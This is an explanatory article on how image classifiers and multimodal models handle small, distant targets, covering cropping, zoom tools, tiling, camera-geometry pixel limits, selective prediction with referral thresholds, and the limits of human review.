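Wildlife cameras are a more realistic test because the animals can be distant and off-centre. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) reports that cropping images with MegaDetector, a detector for wildlife pictures, raised top-1 accuracy by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three datasets. Even with cropping, performance was about 15% lower at new locations.

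Cropping can also work better than a larger input. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) compares crops with whole frames at 224 × 224 and 896 × 896 pixels. The larger input modestly improved two of the three classifiers, but all three did better with crops than with whole frames at either size. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) point out in *To crop or not to crop* that small animals remain difficult to classify.

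A system that classifies only the detector's crops also misses every object the detector misses. If the detector finds 80% of distant dogs and the classifier correctly labels 95% of those crops, recall is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Classifying the whole image when the detector finds no box, as RCOR does, may recover some of the dogs the detector missed.

### Cropping by the model's own attention

Models that answer questions about pictures can choose a crop without a separate detector. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* first tests what a perfectly placed crop would add. The questions are about writing in photographs, and the researchers gave each model the whole picture along with a square crop around the answer:

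| Model | Small text, no crop | Small text, with crop | Large text, no crop | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

Small text filled less than 0.5% of the picture, and large text filled at least 5%. Part of the gain may come from the crop showing where the answer is, since the photographs often contain other writing.

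The researchers then examined whether the models had failed to locate the text or to read it. In four open models, most layers concentrated attention on the correct area, about as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that the models often located the text but couldn't make out its details.

Their cropping method records this attention for each part of the picture when the model starts to answer the question, and divides it by the attention the same part receives when the model starts a general description. Areas with a high ratio matter for this question in particular. The method slides windows of several sizes over the picture, chooses one where the ratio is high compared with its surroundings, and gives the model that crop together with the whole picture.

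On V\*, a test about small details in large photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 42.41% to 62.30% with no extra training. The software first divided each photograph into blocks smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and measured attention in each block, because attention can't locate a target that disappears when the whole photograph is shrunk. Without that step, accuracy reached only 47.64%.

The method added about 1.2 seconds per question on a graphics processor, which is acceptable for sorting photographs but too slow for a car that has to brake. It makes only one crop, so it helps less with counting objects or comparing two that are far apart.

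### Models that call a zoom tool

Some newer models can select a crop themselves. The model receives a reduced copy of the picture and outputs the coordinates of a box, and the software crops that area from the original file and returns it. The model can then answer or zoom again.

A model has to learn how to use a zoom tool. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 72.25% on the V\* benchmark without a zoom tool. With the tool but no training in its use, it scored 15.71%, and after training, their best version scored 89.01% with a single zoom. They also made test images from grids of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance, so that they knew exactly where each answer was. The share of the correct area that the crop covered was the best predictor of a right answer.

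A generous crop is safer than one that cuts off part of the target, but a crop can also be too large. *VisLens* (2026) reports the best results on V\* when crops could cover at most 20% of the picture. In larger crops, the target again filled too little of the image, and smaller crops could miss useful context.

In November 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, compared zooming models on V\* and HR-Bench. HR-Bench has pictures at two resolutions, 4K and 8K, with questions about single objects and about how several objects relate. People score 87% on it, according to *Focus When Necessary* (2026). The last column gives results on ViRA-Bench, a harder test that Lin and colleagues built. Each model used the largest input it accepts:

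| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | ViRA-Bench sets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no zoom | 82.2% | 83.2% | 79.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with zoom | 90.6% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 34.6% |
| ViRA-9B with zoom | 96.2% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 63.3% |
| ViRA-27B with zoom | 97.6% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with zoom | 94.2% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna with zoom | 85.9% | 89.2% | 66.6% | 26.6% |

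The last two are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, run at their highest thinking level. Neither is its maker's strongest model. Several of the models now score higher than people do on HR-Bench.

ViRA-Bench tests whether a model uses small details in an image. Each of its 762 sets contains three versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object, which covers a median of 0.0075% of the picture. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone in one version, a calculator in another and a TV remote in the third. A model solves a set only if it answers correctly for all three versions. If the model ignores the object, the probabilities that it gives each of the three correct answers sum to at most 1, so its chance of solving the set is at most (1/3)³, or 3.7%.

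DeepEyes, an older zooming model, zoomed in on the whole remote and still labelled it "smartphone". When the researchers gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it output "TV remote". The first answer was apparently based on what people usually hold up in a street, even though the crop was clear. The same reliance on context makes a dog on a railway track easy to mistake for a plastic bag.

Lin and colleagues trained their models on sets of this kind to discourage such guesses. They multiplied the training signal for each version by 1 + 0.5q, where q is the estimated chance that the model answers all the other versions correctly. ViRA-9B solved 63.3% of the sets with this factor and 58.7% without it. They also photographed 78 sets with real objects swapped between shots. ViRA-27B solved 76.5% of those, so its results don't depend on traces of editing.

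### Larger inputs and training at several sizes

A larger input avoids having to find the target first, but it is expensive. Doubling the width and height makes a vision transformer's attention calculations 16 times as large. For the dog on the track, with 16-pixel patches, the options compare as follows:

| Input | Width of the dog | Dog's share of the input | Patches | Attention computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
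| Whole frame, padded to 224 × 224 | 7 pixels | 0.10% | 196 | 1 |
| Whole frame at 1,920 × 1,080 | 60 pixels | 0.17% | 8,160 | about 1,700 |
| 40 tiles of 300 × 300, each shrunk to 224 × 224 | 45 pixels | 4.0% of a tile | 7,840 | 40 |
| One 264-pixel crop, shrunk to 224 × 224 | 51 pixels | 5.2% | 196 | 1, plus the detector |

Attention accounts for only part of the computation, and the rest grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. The full-size frame gives the dog the most pixels, but the track around it still takes up the same share of the image.

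Zooming can give better results than a larger input while using less computation. On ViRA-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B without a zoom tool used about 49,000 tokens per set at its largest input, 16.8 megapixels, and solved 12.2% of the sets. With the tool and a limit of 0.5 megapixels on every view, it used about 16,000 tokens and solved 21.1%. A larger input can also make results worse. GPT-6-Luna with the tool solved 55.6% of the sets at 4 megapixels but 26.6% at its maximum of 30.7 megapixels, where it used ten times as many tokens.

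Some systems save computation by zooming only when necessary. *Q-Zoom* (2026) describes one that is more accurate than Thyme, another model that zooms, and runs over four times as fast.

A model also has to recognize targets at the sizes it will receive, and training at several image sizes prepares it for this. NaViT, a transformer that packs pictures of different sizes together, showed that such training need not take extra computation. Lin and colleagues drew a random size limit between 0.5 and 16.8 megapixels for each training photograph. They drew it uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so the average limit was about 4.6 megapixels, little more than a quarter of the maximum. They didn't test the same training at a fixed size, so the benefit of varying the size is unknown.

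Training on crops helps in a similar way. When Janouskova and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt on crops, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 38.0% on ImageNet-A crops but fell by 0.8 points on ordinary ImageNet crops.

### Tiles and false alarms

Tiling cuts the whole frame into pieces and runs the model on each one, so there is no need to guess where the target is. Programs for microscope slides work this way. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) describes neighbouring tiles that overlap by 60%, because a cut can run through an insect. The same insect then appears in several tiles, so the software has to merge the duplicate boxes.

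If tiles overlap by at least the width of the target, some tile will contain all of it. Covering the railway frame with 300 × 300 pixel tiles that overlap by at least 60 pixels takes 40 tiles, in eight columns and five rows. Most will show only gravel and sky. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) points out that processing such background tiles wastes computation, and that the computation required rises with the number of tiles.

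Every tile is also another chance of a false alarm. If the system raises an alert when any tile appears to contain an animal, and each of n tiles has an independent false-alarm rate f, the rate for the whole frame is

$$F = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With 40 tiles and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per tile, F is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%. A camera that checks one frame per second would then raise about 3,400 false alarms a day, compared with 86 for a classifier that checks the whole frame once with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. To match that classifier, the rate per tile would have to fall to about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The operator could achieve this by raising the alert threshold, but the classifier would then miss more dogs.

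Tiles from the same frame aren't independent. A shadow across the track may trigger false alarms in several tiles at once, which concentrates them in fewer frames. The rate per frame could then be well below the 3.9% calculated for 40 independent tiles, and it can't exceed 40 × 0.1% = 4%. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on whole frames, after the software has combined the tiles.

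Published gains from tiling can be misleading. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (2026) explains that researchers usually compare tiles with a whole image at low resolution, so part of the gain comes from the extra pixels. On VisDrone, a set of drone images, a single pass at a higher resolution beat tiling with merged boxes for every detector the study could train at that resolution. For the same amount of computation, higher resolution also helped more than a larger model. Tiling is more useful when the images are too large to train on whole.

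### Detail the camera never recorded

These methods recover detail that resizing would have discarded, but they can't add detail that is missing from the camera image. Software can enlarge the woman in the old security frame from 18 pixels wide to 90, but it calculates the new pixels from the original 18 columns. Enlargement can still help when the target is barely readable, as it did for some models reading blurry digits.

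AI sharpening programs invent plausible detail, which may be wrong. Taesiri and colleagues used one to enlarge the ImageNet-Hard pictures to 4K, then shrank them to each classifier's input size, and accuracy fell slightly. Many of those pictures are difficult for reasons other than blur, so sharpening might still help with small targets, but this test provides no evidence that it does.

The high scores for zooming models come from photographs that recorded the detail. Lin and colleagues kept an object in ViRA-Bench only if its shorter side was at least 28 pixels at full resolution. Before paying for a better model, the railway operator should measure how many pixels a distant dog covers in the camera image and check whether a person can recognise it. If nobody can, the money is better spent on a longer lens or a camera closer to the track.

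## Filtering inputs and withholding uncertain predictions

If distant dogs are too small to classify reliably, the operator may prefer a system that gives no answer to one that answers "empty track". An obvious approach is a filter that rejects every image whose target is too small. But to measure the target, the filter first has to find it, which is what the classifier failed to do. Some filters avoid this circularity and others don't:

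| Filter | What it measures | Does it have to find the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera geometry | how many pixels an object of known size would cover at each distance | no |
| Image quality | blur, darkness or fog | no |
| Distance sensor | how far away an object is | yes, but not in the picture |
| Box size | the width of a detector's box | yes |

### Filters based on a detector's boxes

Suppose the operator adds a detector and sends a frame to a person whenever the detector draws a box less than 32 pixels wide. Of 100 frames that contain a small dog, the detector draws a box around the dog in 60, and these go to review. It draws no box in the other 40, so the filter treats them like empty track and passes them to the classifier. Those 40 probably contain the smallest and faintest dogs, which the classifier is also likely to miss.

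The filter still helps when the detector finds a dog that the classifier would have mislabelled. But a test that checks only frames with a small box exaggerates the benefit, because the filter refers every one of those frames and scores 100%. The useful figure is the share of all small dogs that reach a reviewer, which is 60%.

An operator might also delete small boxes to reduce false alarms. This would turn dogs that the detector had found into misses.

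### Pixels on target from camera geometry

Camera geometry gives the number of pixels a target would cover without anyone having to find it. If W is the image width in pixels and θ the camera's horizontal angle of view, the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

and an object of size S at distance d, measured straight ahead of the camera, covers

$$n = \frac{f\,S}{d}$$

A camera with a 90-degree horizontal view and an image 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of 960 pixels. At 10 metres, an object 0.2 metres long, about the length of a pistol, covers 960 × 0.2 / 10 ≈ 19 pixels. Requiring the object to cover at least 32 pixels limits the range to 6 metres. Readers could use the same calculation to check the school district's account of the Antioch shooting if the district published the pistol's distance from the camera.

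These figures are for the camera image. If the software shrinks the frame from 1,080 to 256 pixels high, the focal length falls to 228 pixels, and a minimum of 32 pixels in the model's input limits the range to 1.4 metres.

A narrower lens extends the range but doesn't widen the area covered. With a 30-degree view, the focal length is about 3,580 pixels and the range is 22 metres. At the limit of its range, either lens covers a strip 12 metres wide, because 32 pixels across 0.2 metres is 160 pixels per metre and the image is 1,920 pixels wide. Covering a wider strip in the same detail requires more pixels or more cameras.

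For a fixed camera, the operator can mark the usable part of the image once, at installation. If a level camera is at height h above flat ground, a point on the ground that appears y pixels below the horizon is at distance fh/y. An object standing there covers

$$n = \frac{S\,y}{h}$$

pixels. With the camera 3 metres up, a 0.2 metre object covers 32 pixels only if it stands at least 480 pixels below the horizon. The frame has 540 rows below the horizon, so only the lowest 60 are usable. A dog 0.75 metres long needs to be only 128 pixels below the horizon, which is 22.5 metres away.

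This calculation depends on the assumed size of the target. A dog facing the camera covers fewer pixels than the same dog seen from the side, so the operator should use the smallest size that matters. Wide-angle lenses also distort the edges of the image, and with a fisheye camera the operator should take measurements at several positions instead of using this formula.

The 32-pixel minimum is only COCO's cutoff for small objects. A better minimum is the size below which recall becomes too low in the operator's own tests.

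### Minimum sizes for human viewers

Engineers have long used minimum sizes for objects that people must recognise on a screen. In the 1950s, John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, measured how much detail observers needed to recognise military targets. He counted detail in cycles. A cycle is one dark bar beside one light bar, and it takes at least two pixels to show.

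Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list the number of cycles across a target that gave a group of observers a 50% chance of success. The last two columns convert these to pixels and to distances for the 90-degree camera:

| Task | Cycles | Minimum pixels | Range for a 0.2 m object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an object of interest | 1.0 | 2 | 96 m |
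| Tell which way it is facing | 1.4 | 2.8 | 69 m |
| Recognise its class, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 | 8 | 24 m |
| Identify which member of the class it is | 6.4 | 12.8 | 15 m |

A 50% chance is too low for most safety systems. A later formula gives the chance of success for any number of cycles N, where N₅₀ is the number in the table and the observer has unlimited time:

$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^E}{1+(N/N_{50})^E}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}$$

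Applied to recognition, this gives 94% at 12 metres, where the object has 8 cycles, and 11% at 48 metres, where it has 2.

Sjaardema and colleagues point out that many people remember the simple rule that detection takes four pixels on target but forget the conditions behind it. Contrast, clutter, viewing angle and the observer all affect the result. In a 1969 test with letters and numbers, individual observers' performance ranged from 50% to 97%. The US Army has since developed successor criteria, described in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*.

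Security planners usually work in pixels per metre, which is f/d. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), the current international standard numbered 62676-4, sets seven levels and replaces the six in the 2014 edition. The descriptions below come from Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a camera maker's guide, and the last two columns again use the 90-degree camera:

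| Level | Pixels per metre | What a viewer can make out | Range | Pixels on a 0.2 m object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | whether an object is moving | 48 m | 4 |
| Outline | 40 | its outline and direction | 24 m | 8 |
| Discern | 80 | whether it is a person, vehicle or animal | 12 m | 16 |
| Perceive | 125 | objects and movements, but no personal characteristics | 7.7 m | 25 |
| Characterise | 250 | type of person, gait, type of vehicle | 3.8 m | 50 |
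| Validate | 500 | a known person, a number plate | 1.9 m | 100 |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | a person's identity with high certainty | 0.6 m | 300 |

Axis says that these levels apply when people interpret the images and that software needs other definitions. Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* (2026) is less strict, reporting that 20 pixels per metre is enough for many automated tasks, such as detecting someone at a perimeter, and that 500 is enough for many face recognition systems. So few pixels may be enough at a perimeter because software can detect movement by comparing successive frames, which a classifier that works on single images can't do.

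Resizing can also reduce an image's detail below the level that the camera meets. Suppose the railway camera has a 90-degree lens and the dog on the track is 0.75 metres long. Since the dog spans 60 pixels, it is 12 metres away and meets the "discern" level, at which a viewer should be able to tell that it is an animal. Shrinking the frame to 256 pixels high reduces the density from 80 to 19 pixels per metre, which is below the lowest level in the standard. The camera therefore provides enough detail for a person in the control room, but the classifier receives much less.

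### Distance sensors and image quality

A radar or lidar unit can measure an object's distance, and the software can then calculate how many pixels the object should cover. The sensor has to detect the object but doesn't have to recognise it. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps between them are 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres and 35 centimetres at 100 metres, where a 20-centimetre object could fall between two beams. Adding the sensor helps because it and the camera often fail for different reasons. For example, darkness can hide a dog from the camera without affecting the lidar.

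Distance sensors work best where the target's position is predictable. At an entrance gate, for example, a sensor can detect when a visitor is too far away, and the system can display a prompt to step forward.

An image-quality filter rejects frames that are too dark, blurred or foggy to classify. Software can estimate sharpness from the differences between neighbouring pixels, and darkness from their average brightness. It can make both estimates without finding the target, but a sharp frame can still pass the filter when the target is too small to classify.

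A single quality score for the whole frame can also miss a local problem. A raindrop on the lens that covers 2% of the frame could hide the dog completely while barely changing the average sharpness. The software can instead divide the frame into blocks and compare each block's sharpness with that of the same block on a clear day. A fixed sharpness threshold would work less well because sky and plain walls never look sharp.

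Another check is to put a marked board at the far edge of the monitored area. If the software can't read the board, it should treat any dog there as unrecognisable too. The IEC standard includes test charts for checking image quality and a procedure for testing detection with moving and camouflaged targets.

Vankadaru and DuTell found that shrinking an image can remove most of the effect of blur and noise, so the operator should measure quality at the size the model receives. A filter that checks the full-size frame could reject images without improving the results.

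### Selective prediction

Selective prediction lets a classifier withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea to Chow in 1970 and its application to deep networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. The usual confidence score is the highest softmax probability, so a classifier that assigns 93.6% to "street" has a confidence of 0.936.

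Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the notation of *ShiftGuard* (2026), if s is a score that rises with the likelihood of an error, τ is the threshold, and e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

$$C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}[\,s_i \le \tau\,], \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,[\,s_i \le \tau\,]}{\sum_i [\,s_i \le \tau\,]}$$

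The brackets count true conditions, as in multi-label scoring. If the classifier withholds every answer, the selective risk is undefined, not zero.

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The ten street pictures from the start provide a small example. The classifier missed two distant pedestrians and raised one false alarm. Suppose its confidence was 0.60 for the false alarm and 0.70 for one of the misses, but 0.98 for the other miss, the second-highest confidence of the ten:

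| Pictures answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 50% |

Withholding the two least confident answers removes two of the three errors. Withholding more raises the error rate, because the remaining error is among the most confident answers.

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but they calculate that area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical screening images, divides the area by the range of coverage tested, which makes the result slightly larger. It also notes that pooling the predictions of five separately calibrated models can give a noticeably different area from averaging the five models' areas. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses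 accuracy instead of risk, so a larger area is better. An operator, however, needs the error rate at one chosen threshold, and has to measure it again after retraining the model.

Some methods also guarantee a maximum error rate. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sets the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level with high probability. This guarantee can be worthless for rare targets. The classifier that missed all 20 small dogs in 10,000 railway frames had an error rate of 0.2%, so it would meet a 1% limit without withholding any answers.

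For a safety system, a more useful curve would plot the share of small targets that the system either reports or refers, against the share of all images it refers.

### When to refer an image

A confidence threshold treats all errors alike, but the decision to refer an image should depend on the costs. Let p be the probability that the image contains a target, c_M the cost of a miss and c_R the cost of a review. Dismissing the image has an expected cost of p × c_M. If the reviewer always judges correctly and in time, referring it costs c_R. Referral is therefore cheaper when

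$$p\,c_M > c_R, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c_R}{c_M}$$

The system could also raise an alarm without a review. If a false alarm costs c_F, this has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F, so referral is cheaper than an immediate alarm when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_F}$$

If a review carries a penalty of 1, a missed dog 1,000 and an unnecessary train stop 50, the system should dismiss frames with less than a 0.1% chance of a dog, stop the train when the chance is above 98%, and send everything in between for review.

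The cost rule can refer frames that an ordinary confidence threshold would accept. The blurred shape on the track was probably a plastic bag, but it had a 2.5% chance of being a dog. A system that withholds answers below 90% confidence would accept "bag", because its confidence is 97.5%. The cost rule would refer the frame, because 2.5% is 25 times its threshold of 0.1%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only a share r of the targets they see, referral still leaves an expected cost of p(1 − r)c_M from misses, and the rule becomes

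$$p > \frac{c_R}{r\,c_M}$$

With r at 50%, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. The less reliable the reviewers are, the fewer images are worth sending to them.

### Whether confidence falls when a small target is missed

The referral rule works only if a missed target still affects the classifier's probabilities, and that effect can be small. In the pooling example, the dog on the track covered 0.4% of the positions, and replacing track with dog at one position shifted that position's evidence by 10.5 points. The dog's presence therefore changes the difference between the two labels' scores by only 0.004 × 10.5 = 0.042.

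This raises the probability of "animal on track" from about 38% for an empty track to 39%. A passing cloud could easily change it by more. Any threshold low enough to refer the frame with the dog would also refer a large share of the empty frames.

Calibration doesn't solve this problem. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the images it gives an 80% chance of containing a dog do contain one. Suppose a calibrated classifier can't tell 20 frames with a small dog from 9,950 frames of empty track. It gives all 9,970 frames the same probability of a dog, 20/9,970, or about 0.2%. Its 99.8% confidence in "empty track" is justified, yet it misses every small dog. If frames were referred for review when the probability of a dog exceeded 0.1%, all 9,970 would be referred, and with a threshold of 0.5%, none would.

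Confidence is useful only when the classifier has detected part of the evidence, which can happen even when it misses the object. The mammography program discussed earlier usually rated the cancers it missed as somewhat suspicious, and the thermal drone detector drew low-scoring boxes around many of the tiny drones it didn't report.

Detectors provide more direct evidence about size. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) divided the boxes that the CenterNet detector drew on COCO images into three size groups to examine how confidence relates to correctness at different sizes. For people, no box in the smallest group had a confidence above 0.86. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore have rejected every small person the detector found.

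A box's chance of being correct also depended on its size, even at the same confidence. Gilg and colleagues tried to correct this by calibrating each size group separately. The standard method replaces every confidence within a range with the share of boxes in that range that were correct. This lowered CenterNet's average precision from 40.1 to 35.7, because it erased the ranking of boxes within each range. A version that kept the ranking raised average precision to 40.4, and the gain reached 0.6 points for some detectors.

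*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reports that detectors' confidence also becomes less accurate near the edges of the image. A single confidence threshold can therefore be too strict in one part of the frame and too lenient in another.

These studies cover only the boxes that a detector drew. An object without a box has no confidence score to correct. For classifiers that label whole images, few published calibration results are split by target size, so an operator can't assume that confidence falls when the classifier misses a small target.

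### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Another approach, out-of-distribution detection, rejects images or objects that differ from the training data. It could flag an unexpected object on the track even if the classifier has no label for it. But a frame of familiar track with a tiny dog looks almost the same as a frame of empty track, so a test of the whole image may find nothing unusual.

Most results for whole images don't show how much object size matters. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods based on CLIP and reported the results by dataset, not by object size. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, its best method also accepted 26% of unfamiliar ones on average. The figure was 55% in a harder test where the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones.

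One of the scores adds the strongest match from any single patch to the score for the whole picture. This might help with small objects, because one patch can change the result. But it could also make the whole picture seem familiar because of one familiar detail.

Models that mark unusual areas within a picture have been tested by size, with mixed results:

- *Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2025) reports an average recall of 96.22% for the smallest quarter of unfamiliar objects in one dataset, where the median object filled 0.142% of the image. In a second dataset, of real scenes, the median was 0.014%, and such tiny objects remained difficult. In the railway frame, 0.014% would be an area of about 17 × 17 pixels.
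- *OoDIS* (2024) compares three methods and finds that all of them had the most difficulty with objects under 1,000 pixels in area. Two of the methods were about equal on medium-sized objects, but one was clearly worse on small ones.

Detectors present a further problem, because a small box can look unusual simply because it is small. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, illustrate this with an invented example. Each box has a distance from the training data. Familiar objects average 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, and unfamiliar objects are 2 points further away in both. The distances have a standard deviation of 1, which gives these rates:

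| Boxes flagged as unfamiliar | One threshold for all boxes | A threshold for each size |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, small | 10% | 5% |
| Familiar, large | 0% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar, small | 76% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar, large | 0% | 64% |

Both approaches flag 5% of familiar objects overall, but the single threshold flags objects only in small boxes, so it misses every unfamiliar object in a large box.

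Their method, PLUM, therefore compares each box only with familiar boxes of similar size, and treats boxes at the edge of the image separately. If S is the box's score, which is higher for more familiar objects, and r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the comparison boxes, its rank is

$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n+1}$$

The system flags the box if u is below a chosen level, such as 5%. At that level, it flags at most 5% of new familiar boxes in each size group, provided they resemble the comparison boxes. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

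PLUM's smallest size group includes every bounding box under about 112 × 112 pixels in the model's input, so it combines tiny objects with fairly large ones. The method corrects for the average effect of size within each group, but it needs a bounding box for the object.

### Setting the threshold with small targets

The same ranking idea can limit misses instead of false alarms. The operator collects 300 independent frames that contain a small dog and were not used in training, then records the classifier's dog probability for each. The 15th-lowest probability becomes the threshold, and the system refers every frame at or above it. If future frames with small dogs resemble the collected ones, the chance that such a frame falls below the threshold is at most 15/301, or about 5%.

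The threshold works even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because it depends only on their order. If small dogs don't affect the probabilities, the threshold will be so low that the system refers nearly every frame. The operator can check for this before installation by running the system on ordinary footage and counting the referrals.

### What happens to rejected images

A system that can reject images needs a third output besides "target" and "no target", such as "not judged". If the software records a rejected image as "no target", the filter itself causes misses.

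Suppose that in 100 frames with a small dog, the classifier reports 20 dogs, answers "empty track" for 30 frames and withholds its answer for 50. Its recall depends on what happens to those 50:

| Treatment of the 50 withheld frames | Dogs found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as "no target" | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Left out of the test | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Sent to reviewers who recognise 90% of the dogs | 65 of 100 | 65% |

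If a supplier excludes frames for which the system withheld a prediction, the reported recall can be twice what an operator who ignores those frames would get. Test reports should therefore count every image and state how many had their predictions withheld.

Rejections also tend to come in bursts. Two hours of fog at one frame per second could produce 7,200 rejected frames, which would take one person ten hours to review at five seconds each. Showing the reviewer one frame for every ten seconds of video would reduce this to an hour, but the reviewer could miss a dog that crossed between the selected frames.

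The system also needs a default action for when no reviewer responds in time. A railway could slow its trains, and a hospital could have a pathologist examine the slide as usual. There is no time for a review in a car travelling at 100 km/h, so the car has to slow down before visibility becomes too poor for its detector.

Areas where the camera geometry prevents recognition need a permanent solution, because no single frame will trigger a review. If the railway camera can recognise a dog only within 22.5 metres, the operator should either cover the track beyond that distance with another camera or run trains there as if it were unmonitored.

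## What human review can and cannot catch

A reviewer can correct a miss only if the missed image reaches them. Whether it does depends on how the operator has arranged the review:

- In alarm review, a person checks only the images in which the system has reported a target.
- In referral review, a person checks the images that the system was too uncertain to answer.
- In full review, a person looks at every image, with or without the model's output.

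Reviewing alarms can remove most of the false ones. Maryland's inspector general for education examined alerts from the Omnilert gun-detection software in Baltimore County's public schools. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to the school district required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required a call. Some of the alerts that didn't require one were still reasonable, because they involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

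If the software doesn't flag a distant pistol, the monitoring staff get no alert to review, so even careful staff can't make up for the miss.

### How many small targets are still missed

Referral review can recover some misses. Suppose a railway classifier misses 60% of small dogs, the system refers 40% of those misses to a person, and reviewers recognise 90% of the dogs they see. The share of small dogs still missed is

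$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.40 \times 0.90) = 0.384$$

or 38.4%. Of 100 small dogs, 36 never reach a reviewer, and reviewers overlook 2.4 of the 24 that do. Perfect reviewers would therefore reduce the misses only to 36%. Referring 60% of the misses instead of 40%, with the same reviewers, would reduce them to 27.6%. The operator can do this by lowering the referral threshold, which the cost rule favours when misses are expensive, but reviewers would also receive more frames of empty track.

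This calculation assumes that the system acts on its own alarms. If reviewers have to confirm the alarms, they will reject some real dogs. With the same rates, the arrangements compare as follows for 100 small dogs:

| Arrangement | Dogs that a reviewer sees | Dogs found |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 40 |
| Alarm review | 40 | 36 |
| Referral review | 24 | 61.6 |
| Alarm and referral review | 64 | 57.6 |
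| Full review | 100 | 90 |

Alarm review finds fewer dogs than no review. Full review finds the most, but if a camera supplies one frame per second and a reviewer needs five seconds per frame, five people have to be watching at all times. These reviewers are also unlikely to recognise 90% of the dogs if nearly every frame shows an empty track.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues were the first to measure it in general visual search. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

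*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 1–30% of images had a target and searches where 40–60% did. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer's impression of each image is a number that averages 0 for images without a target and 2.5 for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer reports a target when the number is above a threshold:

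| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | All errors when 1% of images have a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.00 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Raising the threshold nearly triples misses but cuts total errors by three quarters. A reviewer who tries to make as few errors as possible will therefore tend to miss rare targets, just as a classifier trained for accuracy does.

Reviewers may also stop searching sooner or stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most missed rare targets to drifting attention.

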